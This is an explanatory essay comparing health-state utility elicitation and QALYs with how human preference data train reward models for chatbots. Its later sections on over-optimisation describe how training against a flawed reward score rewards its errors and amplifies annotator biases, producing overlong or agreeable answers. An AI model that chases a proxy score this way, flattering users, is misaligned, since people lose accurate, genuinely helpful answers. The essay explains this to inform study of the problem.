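# What decades of health utility elicitation teach about collecting human preferences for reward models

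## How are health states valued, and how are preference data for reward models collected?

Health utility elicitation means asking people to put a number on how good or bad a state of health is. Health economists have done this for more than fifty years, and health services use the results when deciding which treatments to pay for. Reward modelling is a much newer practice in artificial intelligence. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show people two responses to the same request and record which one each person judges better. They use these judgements to fit a second model that scores any response, then train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

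Health economists and reward model developers both turn people's stated judgments into numbers and act on those numbers. Health economists have documented for decades how such numbers go wrong. Whether the same faults affect reward model data depends partly on how people produce each kind of number.

### Utilities and the QALY

A health service with a fixed budget has to compare treatments whose benefits are measured in different units, such as survivors, pressure ulcers or days without pain. *Health outcomes in economic evaluation* (Whitehead and Ali, 2010) points out that results in such different units give little guide to where money would do most good, and that comparing treatments on survival alone would ignore their effects on quality of life. The usual solution is to measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are the years lived in a health state multiplied by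 that state's health utility. Health utility is a number on a scale where 1 is full health, 0 is equivalent to being dead, and negative values are for states worse than dead.

A person who lives for 10 years in a state with a utility of 0.7 has 10 × 0.7 = 7 QALYs. A treatment that raises the utility of those years to 0.9 without extending life brings the total to 9, a gain of 2 QALYs. A second treatment that adds two years of life at a utility of 0.7 brings the total to 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, a gain of 1.4. Because both gains are in the same unit, an analyst can compare a treatment that only relieves symptoms with one that only prolongs life by dividing the extra cost of each by its gain. If the first treatment costs £60,000 more than current care, each additional QALY costs £30,000.

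In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, makes this calculation for new medicines. NICE's standard appraisals now use a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained, so the imaginary treatment would be within the range. In real appraisals, analysts usually count future QALYs for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, which Whitehead and Ali give as NICE's recommendation in 2010, the 7 QALYs above fall to about 6.

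QALY calculations require cardinal utilities, meaning that the sizes of the differences between them matter as well as their order. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 has to be worth as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, because a sum of QALYs treats the two as equal. A ranking of health states is only ordinal, so it can't supply the values that are multiplied by years of life. Much of the difficulty of health valuation comes from this requirement, because most people can say which of two illnesses they would rather avoid, but few have ever had reason to work out by how much.

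### Methods of elicitation

In a standard gamble, an interviewer describes a health state and asks the respondent to choose between staying in it for certain and taking a gamble that brings full health with probability *p* and death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until the respondent is indifferent between the two. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Wiedermann and Frick, 2014) gives the example of a person who is indifferent when the chance of the better outcome is 0.8. With full health valued at 1 and death at 0, the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the health state's utility is also 0.8. Someone with a milder complaint would demand better odds before risking death, and so would give it a higher utility.

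The step from odds to utility relies on expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose choices meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising a probability-weighted average of utilities. Krabbe (2013), in *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, notes that the standard gamble was long the gold standard of health valuation because it is based on this theory, although people's choices systematically violate the theory's assumptions and many respondents struggle with probabilities.

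The time trade-off replaces risk with time. Respondents compare a longer period in the impaired state, usually ten years, with a shorter period in full health, and the interviewer varies the shorter period until the two seem equally good. In Wiedermann and Frick's example, a person judges 7 healthy years equal to 10 years with frequent headaches. If full health has a utility of 1 and life with headaches has a utility of *u*, then 10*u* = 7 and *u* = 0.7. The calculation assumes that the value of a year with headaches is the same however many such years there are, which Krabbe lists among the method's weaknesses. The time trade-off has nonetheless become the dominant technique in health economics.

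*Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* (Stainer, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) estimated utilities for a rare inherited disease that makes the skin blister at the slightest injury. The researchers wrote six short descriptions of life as a patient, from mild to severe, and three of life as a carer, and dermatologists and a patient representative checked the wording. Trained interviewers then visited 120 members of the British public at home. Each participant first rated every description from 0 to 100 as a warm-up, then traded years of healthy life against ten years in each state. The researchers dropped participants who gave every state the same value, including any who refused to give up any time, which left 115. Average utilities for the patient states ranged from 0.82 for the mildest to 0.54 for the most severe.

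Some respondents say they would rather die at once than spend ten years in the diseased state. The ordinary time trade-off cannot record this preference, because nobody can accept fewer than zero healthy years. Stainer and colleagues therefore added ten healthy years before the diseased ones. Respondents chose between *t* years in full health and ten healthy years followed by ten in the diseased state, and the state's utility was (*t* − 10)/10. A respondent who finds 6 healthy years as good as the twenty-year life would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten diseased ones, so the state's utility is −0.4.

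On a visual analogue scale, the respondent marks a health state's place on a line that runs from the worst to the best imaginable health, usually numbered from 0 to 100, without making any trade-off. Interviewers like to begin with this task because it is quick and people understand it. Whitehead and Ali report that economists generally rank it below the gamble and the time trade-off because respondents rate the state rather than make a choice. Wiedermann and Frick go further and would trust the marks only for the order of the states.

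In a person trade-off, respondents judge public programmes rather than outcomes in their own lives. They have money for one of two programmes and must say how many people the second would have to treat to be as worthwhile as the first. Suppose the first gives 100 healthy people an extra year of life, and the second relieves *n* people of a chronic condition for a year. If a respondent finds them equal at *n* = 400, each year of relief is worth a quarter of a healthy year of life, so the utility of living with the condition is 1 − 100/400 = 0.75. *Describing the Development of a Health State Valuation Protocol* reports that the Global Burden of Disease study of 1996 put questions of this type to medical experts. That project, which estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease, uses disability weights. A disability weight is 1 minus the utility, so full health has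 a weight of 0, a state equivalent to death has a weight of 1, and the condition in the example has a weight of 0.25. Wiedermann and Frick add that many people refuse the person trade-off because they do not want to discriminate between groups of patients.

The gamble and both trade-offs take time, and Wiedermann and Frick consider them too complicated for a paper questionnaire that respondents fill in alone. In a pairwise comparison, the respondent only has to read two descriptions and say which is better or, in some surveys, which of two people is healthier. Economists call a planned series of such questions a discrete choice experiment, a technique they borrowed from transport and marketing research. Respondents don't have to search for a point of indifference, so the questions work in an online survey. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*,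 collected paired comparisons online from 3,994 Dutch adults, about thirty times as many people as Stainer and colleagues visited at home.

However, a single choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much, so analysts need a statistical model to turn many choices into a scale. That scale has no units and no zero, so health economists use extra information to set both. The most common way, according to *Developing an Australian utility value set*, is to attach a length of life to each option. In that study of children's dental health, respondents chose between combinations of symptoms that lasted 6 months, 4 years, 7 years or 10 years before death. Their choices show how much lifetime people give up to avoid a symptom, which lets analysts set dead at 0 and full health at 1.

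Even when the same person values the same state, these methods can return different numbers, as Whitehead and Ali acknowledge.

### From answers to a value set

Hospitals and trials cannot run a standard gamble with every patient, so they hand out a short questionnaire, most often the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, each question has five answers, from no problems to extreme problems. Each of the 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of answers is a health state, and a published table called a value set gives a utility for each state.

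The five-level questionnaire describes 3,125 health states, too many for any survey to value by time trade-off. Researchers now ask a sample of the public about a selection of states and fit a regression to predict the values of the rest. For the United Kingdom's 2026 value set, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, held 1,200 interviews about 102 states. The questionnaire previously had three answer levels and 243 states. According to *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments*, the move to five levels made interview studies so much more costly that the EuroQol Group, which owns the questionnaire, began to look at pairwise choices as an alternative.

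Some countries combine two kinds of question to value health states. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* describes interviews with 1,079 adults, who each completed 10 time trade-offs and 12 pairwise choices. The researchers fitted one model to both sets of answers, and it gave 236 of the 3,125 states (7.6%) a value below zero.

The simplest model behind a value set starts at 1 for full health and subtracts an amount for each reported problem. If slight trouble with walking subtracted 0.05 and moderate pain 0.08 (both figures invented), a patient with only those two problems would have a utility of 0.87. The patient fills in the questionnaire and an analyst looks up the utility, but other people judged years earlier how bad that pain is compared with death. NICE (2026) requires the values to come from a representative sample of the public and to be collected with a method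 that makes people choose.

### Preference data and reward models

Developers of language models turned to stated judgments for a different reason. A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it cannot check most of what people ask of a chatbot, because nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind reply. But people can usually say which of two replies is better, even when they could not write the better one themselves. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives this as a core intuition behind the method.

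Reward models are trained on preference data, which record which of two or more responses to a prompt an annotator judged better. An annotator is a person paid or asked to judge model responses. Typically, the annotator reads a prompt, which may be a single question or a long conversation, and picks the better of two model-generated responses. In a multi-turn session, the conversation may continue from the chosen response, and the annotator then compares two more.

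Many interfaces record more than which response a person prefers. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint and so no ties. Other interfaces have five points and allow a tie, and some consumer products record only a thumb up or down on a single reply. Lambert describes common practice as training only on which response won, even when the answers were given on the eight-point scale. Reward-model developers often discard a rough measure of strength of preference, which health economists work hard to obtain from their respondents.

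Annotators usually follow long instructions that the buyer of the data has agreed with their employer, covering priorities and awkward cases. The instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, include several pages on how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a good part of the early batches. Developers also want the comparisons to include responses from their current model or a closely related one, because a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data. They therefore collect comparisons in rounds, as Meta did in 14 rounds for Llama 2.

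The next step turns the choices into scores. A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give any response a single score. In practice it is usually a language model whose final layer produces a number where it would otherwise produce the next word. Developers nearly always link scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

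P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 102.

Fitting means finding scores under which the recorded choices were as probable as possible. For one comparison in which the annotator chose response *w* and rejected response *l*, maximising the probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm:

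loss = −log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)).

Training lowers the average of this loss over the pairs. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1 point and about 1.31 if it trails by 1 point. Each pair adjusts the scores in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong change it most. Over many thousands of comparisons, the network learns which features of a text are associated with being chosen, and it can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

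Those features need not include correctness. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is only the better of the two. A response can therefore be labeled the winner even when both are wrong.

The last stage uses the scores. The language model generates responses to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, so that the quantity they maximise is

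average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

with β setting how tight the leash is. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs, but the best-known way of doing so, direct preference optimisation, keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Human preference data in 2026

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as fitting a reward model to the choices of many crowdworkers, then optimising against it. Training now combines human comparisons with other signals.

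An AI judge is a language model that picks the better response in place of a human annotator. It costs far less than a person and is always available, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI judgments or ready-made reward models instead of any human data. The leading developers have not made public how they divide the work between people and machines. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences are in Nvidia's HelpSteer series.

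Developers need neither kind of judgment when a program can check the result. In mathematics, for example, training can reward correct solutions directly. Some writing tasks can also do without judgment. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer generates one poem with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, then marks the first as chosen, so there is no labelling cost. Lambert adds in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, that in narrow domains pairs built this way can work better than pairs that someone has judged for quality.

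Grading with a written rubric is partly judgment and partly checking. For each prompt, someone lists what a good response must contain, and often how many points each item earns, and a model grades responses against the list. People write criteria instead of comparing finished responses. Health economists' experience is still relevant, because deciding that a correct diagnosis earns five points and a considerate tone one point is a cardinal judgment, of the kind that respondents in valuation studies find hard.

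Human comparisons remain most important where no check exists and where taste or values matter. Developers use them to test the substitutes, commonly by measuring how often an AI judge agrees with people. Human comparisons are also widely used to evaluate models. Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote, sells such comparisons to companies. According to Lambert's lecture, it reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting that business. A systematic fault in how people compare responses would therefore matter even to developers who never train on human labels.

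### Where the two practices match and where they part

Disability weights and reward scores can be estimated with almost the same statistical model, for historical reasons. Krabbe traces the model to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that every object has a value on a scale that nobody can observe directly (a latent scale), and that each judgment adds a random error to that value. People choose whichever object seems better at that moment, so the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two underlying values. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the result is the probit model that Haagsma and Charalampous fitted to their Dutch comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead, and for choices between pairs the two models are nearly identical. One of the first composite indexes of health, from 1970, came with a proposal to use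 Thurstone's method.

The two fields also share a weak foundation. The Lambert lecture traces the use of a single reward score back to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which also justifies the standard gamble. It then lists how annotators violate the theorem's conditions: their preferences change over time, depend on context and framing, and can be circular. Health economists faced the same objections to the gamble and kept measuring, but paid more attention to what their respondents actually do.

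Annotators can see what they are judging, whereas respondents in health-state studies mostly have to imagine it. Participants in the skin-disease study had to picture ten years of blisters, dressings and broken sleep from a short description and a diagram of wounds. An annotator has both responses on the screen and can reread them, which removes one large source of error, at least for qualities that show in the text, such as tone or clarity. This helps less when a response's value depends on its consequences. An annotator in a hurry may have to guess from appearances whether medical advice is sound or a long program does what it should.

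Health valuation data also cover their subject much more fully than preference data do. In the skin-disease study, more than 100 people valued each of the nine descriptions, so individual error largely averages out. The number of possible prompts and responses is unlimited, and preference data include very few of them, so a reward model has to extrapolate from texts that someone judged to texts that nobody did. A value set also extrapolates, but only across the 3,125 possible combinations of answers to five questions with five options each, and a reader can inspect the value for every combination.

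Health utilities have anchors, which are fixed reference points that make values from different questions or people comparable. The anchors are dead at 0 and full health at 1, and they let an analyst compare a year of migraine with a year of life. Reward scores have no anchors, and ordinary preference data contain no response that serves the same purpose as "dead". The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add 10 points to every response to one prompt without changing any prediction. If a poem scores 4 and a tax answer scores 2, the comparisons alone don't show that the poem is better.

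The two fields differ most in how the results are used. A value set is applied as it stands. If it puts a state at 0.65 when the public's considered view is 0.60, every patient in that state is valued 0.05 too high. That may affect a funding decision, but the error does not grow with use, because a drug company cannot generate thousands of new health states and keep the ones that the value set overvalues.

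Training against a reward model does something close to that. Suppose that all possible responses to a prompt are equally good, and that the reward model's scores differ only through random error with a standard deviation of 1. A response picked at random has an average error of zero. The higher-scoring of two has an average error of about 0.56, and the highest-scoring of a hundred about 2.5, so the error in the winning score grows as more responses are compared. Real responses do differ in quality, so training also finds real improvements, but it cannot distinguish them from errors in the score. Lambert and colleagues describe this kind of over-optimisation as a known problem of RLHF, in which the language model's output keeps changing after the score has stopped rising.

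The errors of a real reward model are also not random. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, strong openings and replies that agree with them, and Lambert's chapter warns that these biases pass easily from the data into the final model. In a table of utilities, a slight bias of this sort would shift some values by a few hundredths. In a reward model, it rewards the chatbot for moving further in the same direction during training, so a mild preference among annotators for longer answers can produce a chatbot that cannot answer briefly.

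## Why do different methods give different answers about the same thing?

The standard gamble usually gives the highest utility for a health state, the time trade-off a lower one and the visual analogue scale the lowest. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) found this order in a review of 164 studies published between 1966 and 1999. In one of those studies, 60 healthy volunteers valued life with moderate angina, the recurring chest pain of heart disease. Their average was 0.903 by standard gamble, 0.832 by time trade-off and 0.718 on a rating scale that ran from death to perfect health.

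Differences of this size can change a funding decision. Suppose a treatment costs £60,000 more than current care and restores a patient with moderate angina to full health for ten years. The gamble gives a gain of 10 × (1 − 0.903) = 0.97 QALYs, at about £62,000 each. The time trade-off gives a gain of 1.68 QALYs at about £36,000 each, and the rating scale gives 2.82 at about £21,000 each. Against NICE's threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, the treatment is good value by the rating scale, slightly too expensive by the time trade-off, and far too expensive by the gamble.

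This order was reversed in the review's averages for kidney-transplant patients, which were 0.798 on the rating scale, 0.721 by time trade-off and 0.565 by gamble. Those answers came from different groups of patients in different studies, however, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy* (Wu, Samargandy and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem by giving two tasks to the same 261 people, who imagined needing surgery for thyroid cancer. The gamble gave average utilities of 0.93 to 0.94, and the visual analogue scale gave 0.54 to 0.55. The researchers had already excluded 98 people who refused one risk of death in the gamble and then accepted a higher one.

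A recent review, *Do we agree on health state outcomes* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026), found a much smaller gap. Across eight pooled comparisons between the time trade-off and another direct method, the average difference was only −0.01. This average combines six comparisons with the gamble and two with the visual analogue scale, so differences in opposite directions partly cancel. The time trade-off gave a lower average than the gamble in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 0.06. Nearly all the studies in the review asked patients about their own current health, which may be easier to value than an imagined state.

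Two methods can also give similar averages but very different values for the same person. In a Chinese study of psoriasis patients that Balázs and Brodszky included, the average time trade-off and gamble values differed by 0.03. For about 95% of patients, the time trade-off value was between 0.50 below the gamble value and 0.44 above it.

Some of the variation comes from differences in how researchers run the time trade-off. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, report no scientific consensus on the procedure. Among the studies in the 2026 review, some researchers offered ten years and others the patient's own remaining life expectancy, and the top of the scale was either full health or perfect vision. Time trade-off utilities from different studies therefore may not be comparable.

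### Risk, loss and the value of future years

Risk aversion is the simplest explanation for the gamble's high values. Many people dislike risking immediate death even when the odds are good, so they accept the gamble only at a higher probability of full health, which raises the recorded utility. Two people may find headaches equally unpleasant, but the more cautious one will give life with headaches a higher utility. Under expected utility theory, the same number reflects both dislike of the state and dislike of gambling. Analysts then apply that number to patients who face no gamble.

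In 2002 the health economist Han Bleichrodt proposed a more detailed explanation based on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually make risky choices. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and give probabilities more or less weight than they deserve. Bleichrodt argued that these habits affect the gamble and the time trade-off differently.

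Probability weighting affects only the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman described it with the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where *p* is the stated probability, *w*(*p*) is the weight it carries in the decision, and γ sets the amount of distortion. At γ = 1 there is none. Below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. From gambles for money, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains.

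If a respondent is indifferent between a health state and a gamble with a 0.85 chance of full health, the standard calculation sets the state's utility at 0.85. With γ = 0.61, 0.85^0.61 is 0.906 and 0.15^0.61 is 0.314. Their sum, 1.220, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.385, so *w*(0.85) = 0.906/1.385 = 0.65. The respondent reacts to an 85% chance as if it were 65%. The gamble and the health state are both worth 0.65 to this person, so the standard calculation overstates the utility by 0.20.

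Loss aversion raises values in both methods. In the time trade-off, respondents start from ten years in the impaired state, so the years they give up feel like a loss. Recall the person who judges 7 healthy years equal to 10 years with headaches, and whose utility for headaches therefore came out at 0.7. Choosing the healthy years means gaining 1 − *u* in quality for 7 years and losing 3 years worth *u* each. If losses count double, indifference requires

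7 × (1 − u) = 2 × 3 × u,

which gives *u* = 7/13, or 0.54. This person dislikes headaches a good deal more than the recorded 0.7 suggests, but also hates to give up years.

The same reasoning applies to the gamble if respondents take the impaired state as their reference point. Winning is then a gain of 1 − *u*, and dying is a loss of *u*. If losses count double and probabilities are not distorted, then for the respondent who is indifferent at 0.85, 0.85 × (1 − *u*) = 2 × 0.15 × *u*, so the utility falls from 0.85 to 0.74.

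How people value future years affects only the time trade-off. Respondents give up their last years, and many people care less about health in the distant future than about health soon. They therefore give up more years than they otherwise would, which makes the impaired state look worse than it is to them. Someone who discounts each later year by 5% and accepts 7 healthy years in place of 10 with headaches has a utility of about 0.75, not 0.70. The gamble avoids this problem because full health and the impaired state last equally long.

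Marking a visual analogue scale doesn't require the respondent to accept risk or give up years of life, so none of these influences raises or lowers the mark. The table shows which way each one moves the recorded utility in the usual case, where the respondent demands a fairly high chance of full health and prefers good health sooner.

| Influence | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Visual analogue scale |
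|---|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on large probabilities | Raises it | No effect | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Raises it | Raises it | No effect |
| Discounting of future years | No effect | Lowers it | No effect |

Two influences raise the values from the standard gamble and none lowers them, while the influences on the time trade-off partly offset each other. This is consistent with the gamble usually giving higher values than the time trade-off.

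### Correcting the answers

If these influences cause the gap, removing them should close it. *QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) tested this on 99 students at the Rotterdam School of Management. Two refused to trade any years and were excluded, leaving 97. The students imagined reaching 50 in perfect health and then contracting a disease that would affect their remaining 20 years. They used both methods to value three EQ-5D health states. The mildest had slight problems with walking and usual activities. The next had moderate problems with walking, slight pain, and slight problems with usual activities. The worst had severe pain, moderate problems with walking and usual activities, and slight problems with self-care.

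The students also answered separate questions about medicines that might lengthen or shorten their lives. The researchers used each student's answers to estimate how strongly losses outweighed gains, how probabilities translated into decision weights, and how the value of extra or lost years changed with their number. The typical student weighted losses twice as heavily as gains, and 72% were loss averse to some degree. The researchers then recalculated each student's utilities using that student's own estimates.

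| Health state | Time trade-off, uncorrected | Standard gamble, uncorrected | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Middle | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Worst | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Before a correction based on prospect theory, the standard gamble gave values 0.09 to 0.13 higher than the time trade-off. After the correction, the gaps were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant. Prospect theory can therefore account for most of the disagreement between the two methods, at least in this group.

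Discounting should make uncorrected time trade-off values too low, so correcting only for how people value future years should raise them. In this experiment, that correction lowered them instead, from 0.67 to 0.61 for the mildest state. The students felt the first years they lost more keenly than later ones, which affects the values in the same direction as loss aversion.

The result also depended on the correction method. The figures in the table use decision weights taken directly from each student's answers. When Lipman and colleagues instead fitted standard formulas, including the Tversky–Kahneman function, significant gaps of about 0.1 remained. The students' typical γ for gains was 0.92, much closer to 1 than the textbook value of 0.61 from money gambles. With a γ of 0.92, the respondent who is indifferent at 0.85 has a corrected utility of 0.83, so correcting with 0.61 could remove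 far more than the actual distortion.

Another weakness is that the researchers had to assume a reference point. They chose the impaired state, but some respondents may compare everything with full health or with their own expected lifespan. With γ = 0.61 for gains and losses and no loss aversion, the same answer of 0.85 becomes 0.65 if the respondent counts both outcomes as gains over death, and 0.74 if the respondent measures them from the impaired state.

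The corrected values are also hard to believe, which matters because two methods can agree and both be wrong. A utility of 0.49 for the mildest state implies that someone with slight trouble walking and doing daily activities should give up about half their remaining life to be rid of both problems. The Dutch public's value set puts that state at 0.876. The students' uncorrected value was already well below this, which the researchers attribute largely to a young and healthy sample, and the correction lowered it further.

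Later work supports the direction of the corrections better than their size. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020), in *What is it going to be, TTO or SG*, let respondents review and change their own valuations. Respondents thought the time trade-off reflected their views better than the standard gamble did, and on average they lowered their values. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, then used the approach with 150 members of the Dutch public and extended it to health states worse than dead. Corrected utilities were generally lower, and respondents' own adjustments were again in the same direction. But some people valued later years more than earlier ones, so applying one discount rate to everyone would have moved these people's utilities in the wrong direction.

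Correction can also widen a gap instead of closing it. Adults give a health state a higher utility when they value it for a ten-year-old than for themselves, because they are reluctant to shorten a child's life. Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, measured loss aversion from both perspectives in 100 British adults and corrected for it. The correction considerably increased both the difference between the perspectives and the spread of individual values. They concluded that it was unclear whether anyone should apply the correction in practice.

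A disagreement about what counts as a bias underlies the technical problems. The paper on the 2019 experiment avoids calling loss aversion irrational and uses "bias" only for departures from the standard model. If people really would suffer more from losing a year than they would enjoy gaining one, correcting for loss aversion removes part of what they care about. If their reluctance comes from the question presenting the years as something to give up, a patient who never faces that trade has no reason to be bound by it. Both views predict that the correction will bring the methods into agreement, so agreement cannot show which view is right.

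### Ratings and comparisons of model responses

Annotators who judge two chatbot responses risk nothing and give up no years of life, so if their answers depend on the method, the cause must be something else. Health economists have also found gaps between methods that loss aversion doesn't explain. *Using the Choice Sequence in Time Trade-Off as Discrete Choices* analyzes the separate choices that people make on the way to a time trade-off answer. It calculates utilities from the final answers in the usual way, then fits a choice model to the steps that led to them. The two sets of values agreed well for severe states, but for the mildest state the choice model's value was 0.37 higher, even though both sets came from the same people's answers.

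Psychologists have found that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they adjust one option until it matches another. An annotator choosing between two responses may decide on accuracy alone, but may give more credit for style or completeness when scoring each response separately.

However, direct rankings and ratings do not always conflict. *Review of disability weight studies* reports that, in studies that used several techniques, rankings of health states agreed slightly better with visual analogue ratings than with trade-off values. This suggests that ratings and comparisons of text might also agree fairly well.

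*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that scoring responses separately and comparing them directly gave the same preference on only 40.6% of pairs. The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of that year. One group of 13 crowdworkers scored each response on its own from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 saw the pairs and chose the better response or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three. The researchers converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s were a tie, and compared these with the direct choices.

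The 59.4% that disagreed include two very different kinds of case. The rows below regroup the study's own figures.

| Ratings compared with direct choices | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie under both methods | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the direct choice | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the direct choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

About 45 percentage points of the disagreement come from pairs that were tied under only one method, and about 14 come from true reversals. A tie under one method need not mean that anyone changed their mind. A seven-point scale is coarse, and most responses scored above 4, so two responses of slightly different quality can easily get the same score. Reversals are more serious, and they occurred in about a third of the pairs that had a winner under both methods.

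Even so, the method may not cause most of this disagreement. The researchers also compared one annotator's direct choice with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, ratings and direct choices agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% exact matches plus half of the 45% where only one side was a tie). Changing both the method and the people therefore produced no more disagreement than changing only the people. Agreement is low in both cases. Without half points, ratings and direct choices agree 40.6% of the time, compared with the 33% that would result from randomly shuffling the labels while keeping their overall proportions.

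In a further test in the study, new annotators scored both responses side by side on the 1-to-7 scale, and their scores disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. The researchers suggest that seeing the responses together may have changed the judgments, but two rounds of noisy ratings could also differ this much.

AI judges give cleaner evidence that the method affects the answer, because the same model can both rate and compare responses. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, do both for about 42,000 pairs of responses. The two methods gave the same verdict on 42% of the pairs. On about 49%, one method produced a tie and the other a preference, and on about 9% they favored opposite responses. Some of the ties arose because the researchers counted a comparison as a tie whenever the model changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the responses. GPT-4,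 a much stronger model, still gave different verdicts under the two methods on about half of a smaller set.

It is less clear what the annotators weighed differently. In one published example, those who compared the responses preferred a dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the reverse, with human annotators rating denser responses higher but favouring accuracy when they compare. The researchers also found that pairs with conflicting verdicts were closer in quality than the rest. When two responses are close in quality, a small change in what an annotator attends to can reverse the verdict.

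The choice of method also affected which trained model looked better. One reward model was trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human annotators then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When the annotators compared responses directly, the win rate was 33.9% for a randomly chosen Alpaca response, 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's pick and 45.1% for the comparison-trained model's pick. By this measure, training on comparisons appeared to help about twice as much as training on ratings.

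The comparison-trained reward model had a clear advantage when the annotators compared responses, but that advantage disappeared when they rated the responses instead. Under rating, the gains over a random response were 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained one, a difference too small to mean much on 553 prompts. A developer who collects comparisons for training and also measures progress with comparisons could therefore overestimate the improvement, since part of the gain may be specific to that way of judging.

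### Newer comparisons of the two methods

Alpaca's responses were short and often poor by the standards of 2026, and the annotators were crowdworkers on a general marketplace. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used better data. Annotators from a specialist company first scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities. The same annotators then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, with no option to call a tie. At least three annotators judged most pairs.

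Here the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But the design favours agreement, because the annotators chose between the responses just after scoring both, and few people would prefer a response they had just rated two points lower. The researchers also averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and discarded the pairs on which annotators differed widely.

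The comparisons still added information, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores showed a consistent preference for one response. This fits the explanation that one-sided ties come from coarse scales, with annotators seeing differences too small to record on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues also report that in early experiments, preferences calculated from ratings were comparatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry reward models.

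Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons performed about equally well, as long as training used the strength of each preference. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%. A Bradley–Terry model that gave more weight to stronger preferences reached 92.7%, and one that used only the winner reached 91.5%. Training on ratings first and then on weighted comparisons raised the score to 93.7%, and a further adjustment brought it to 94.1%.

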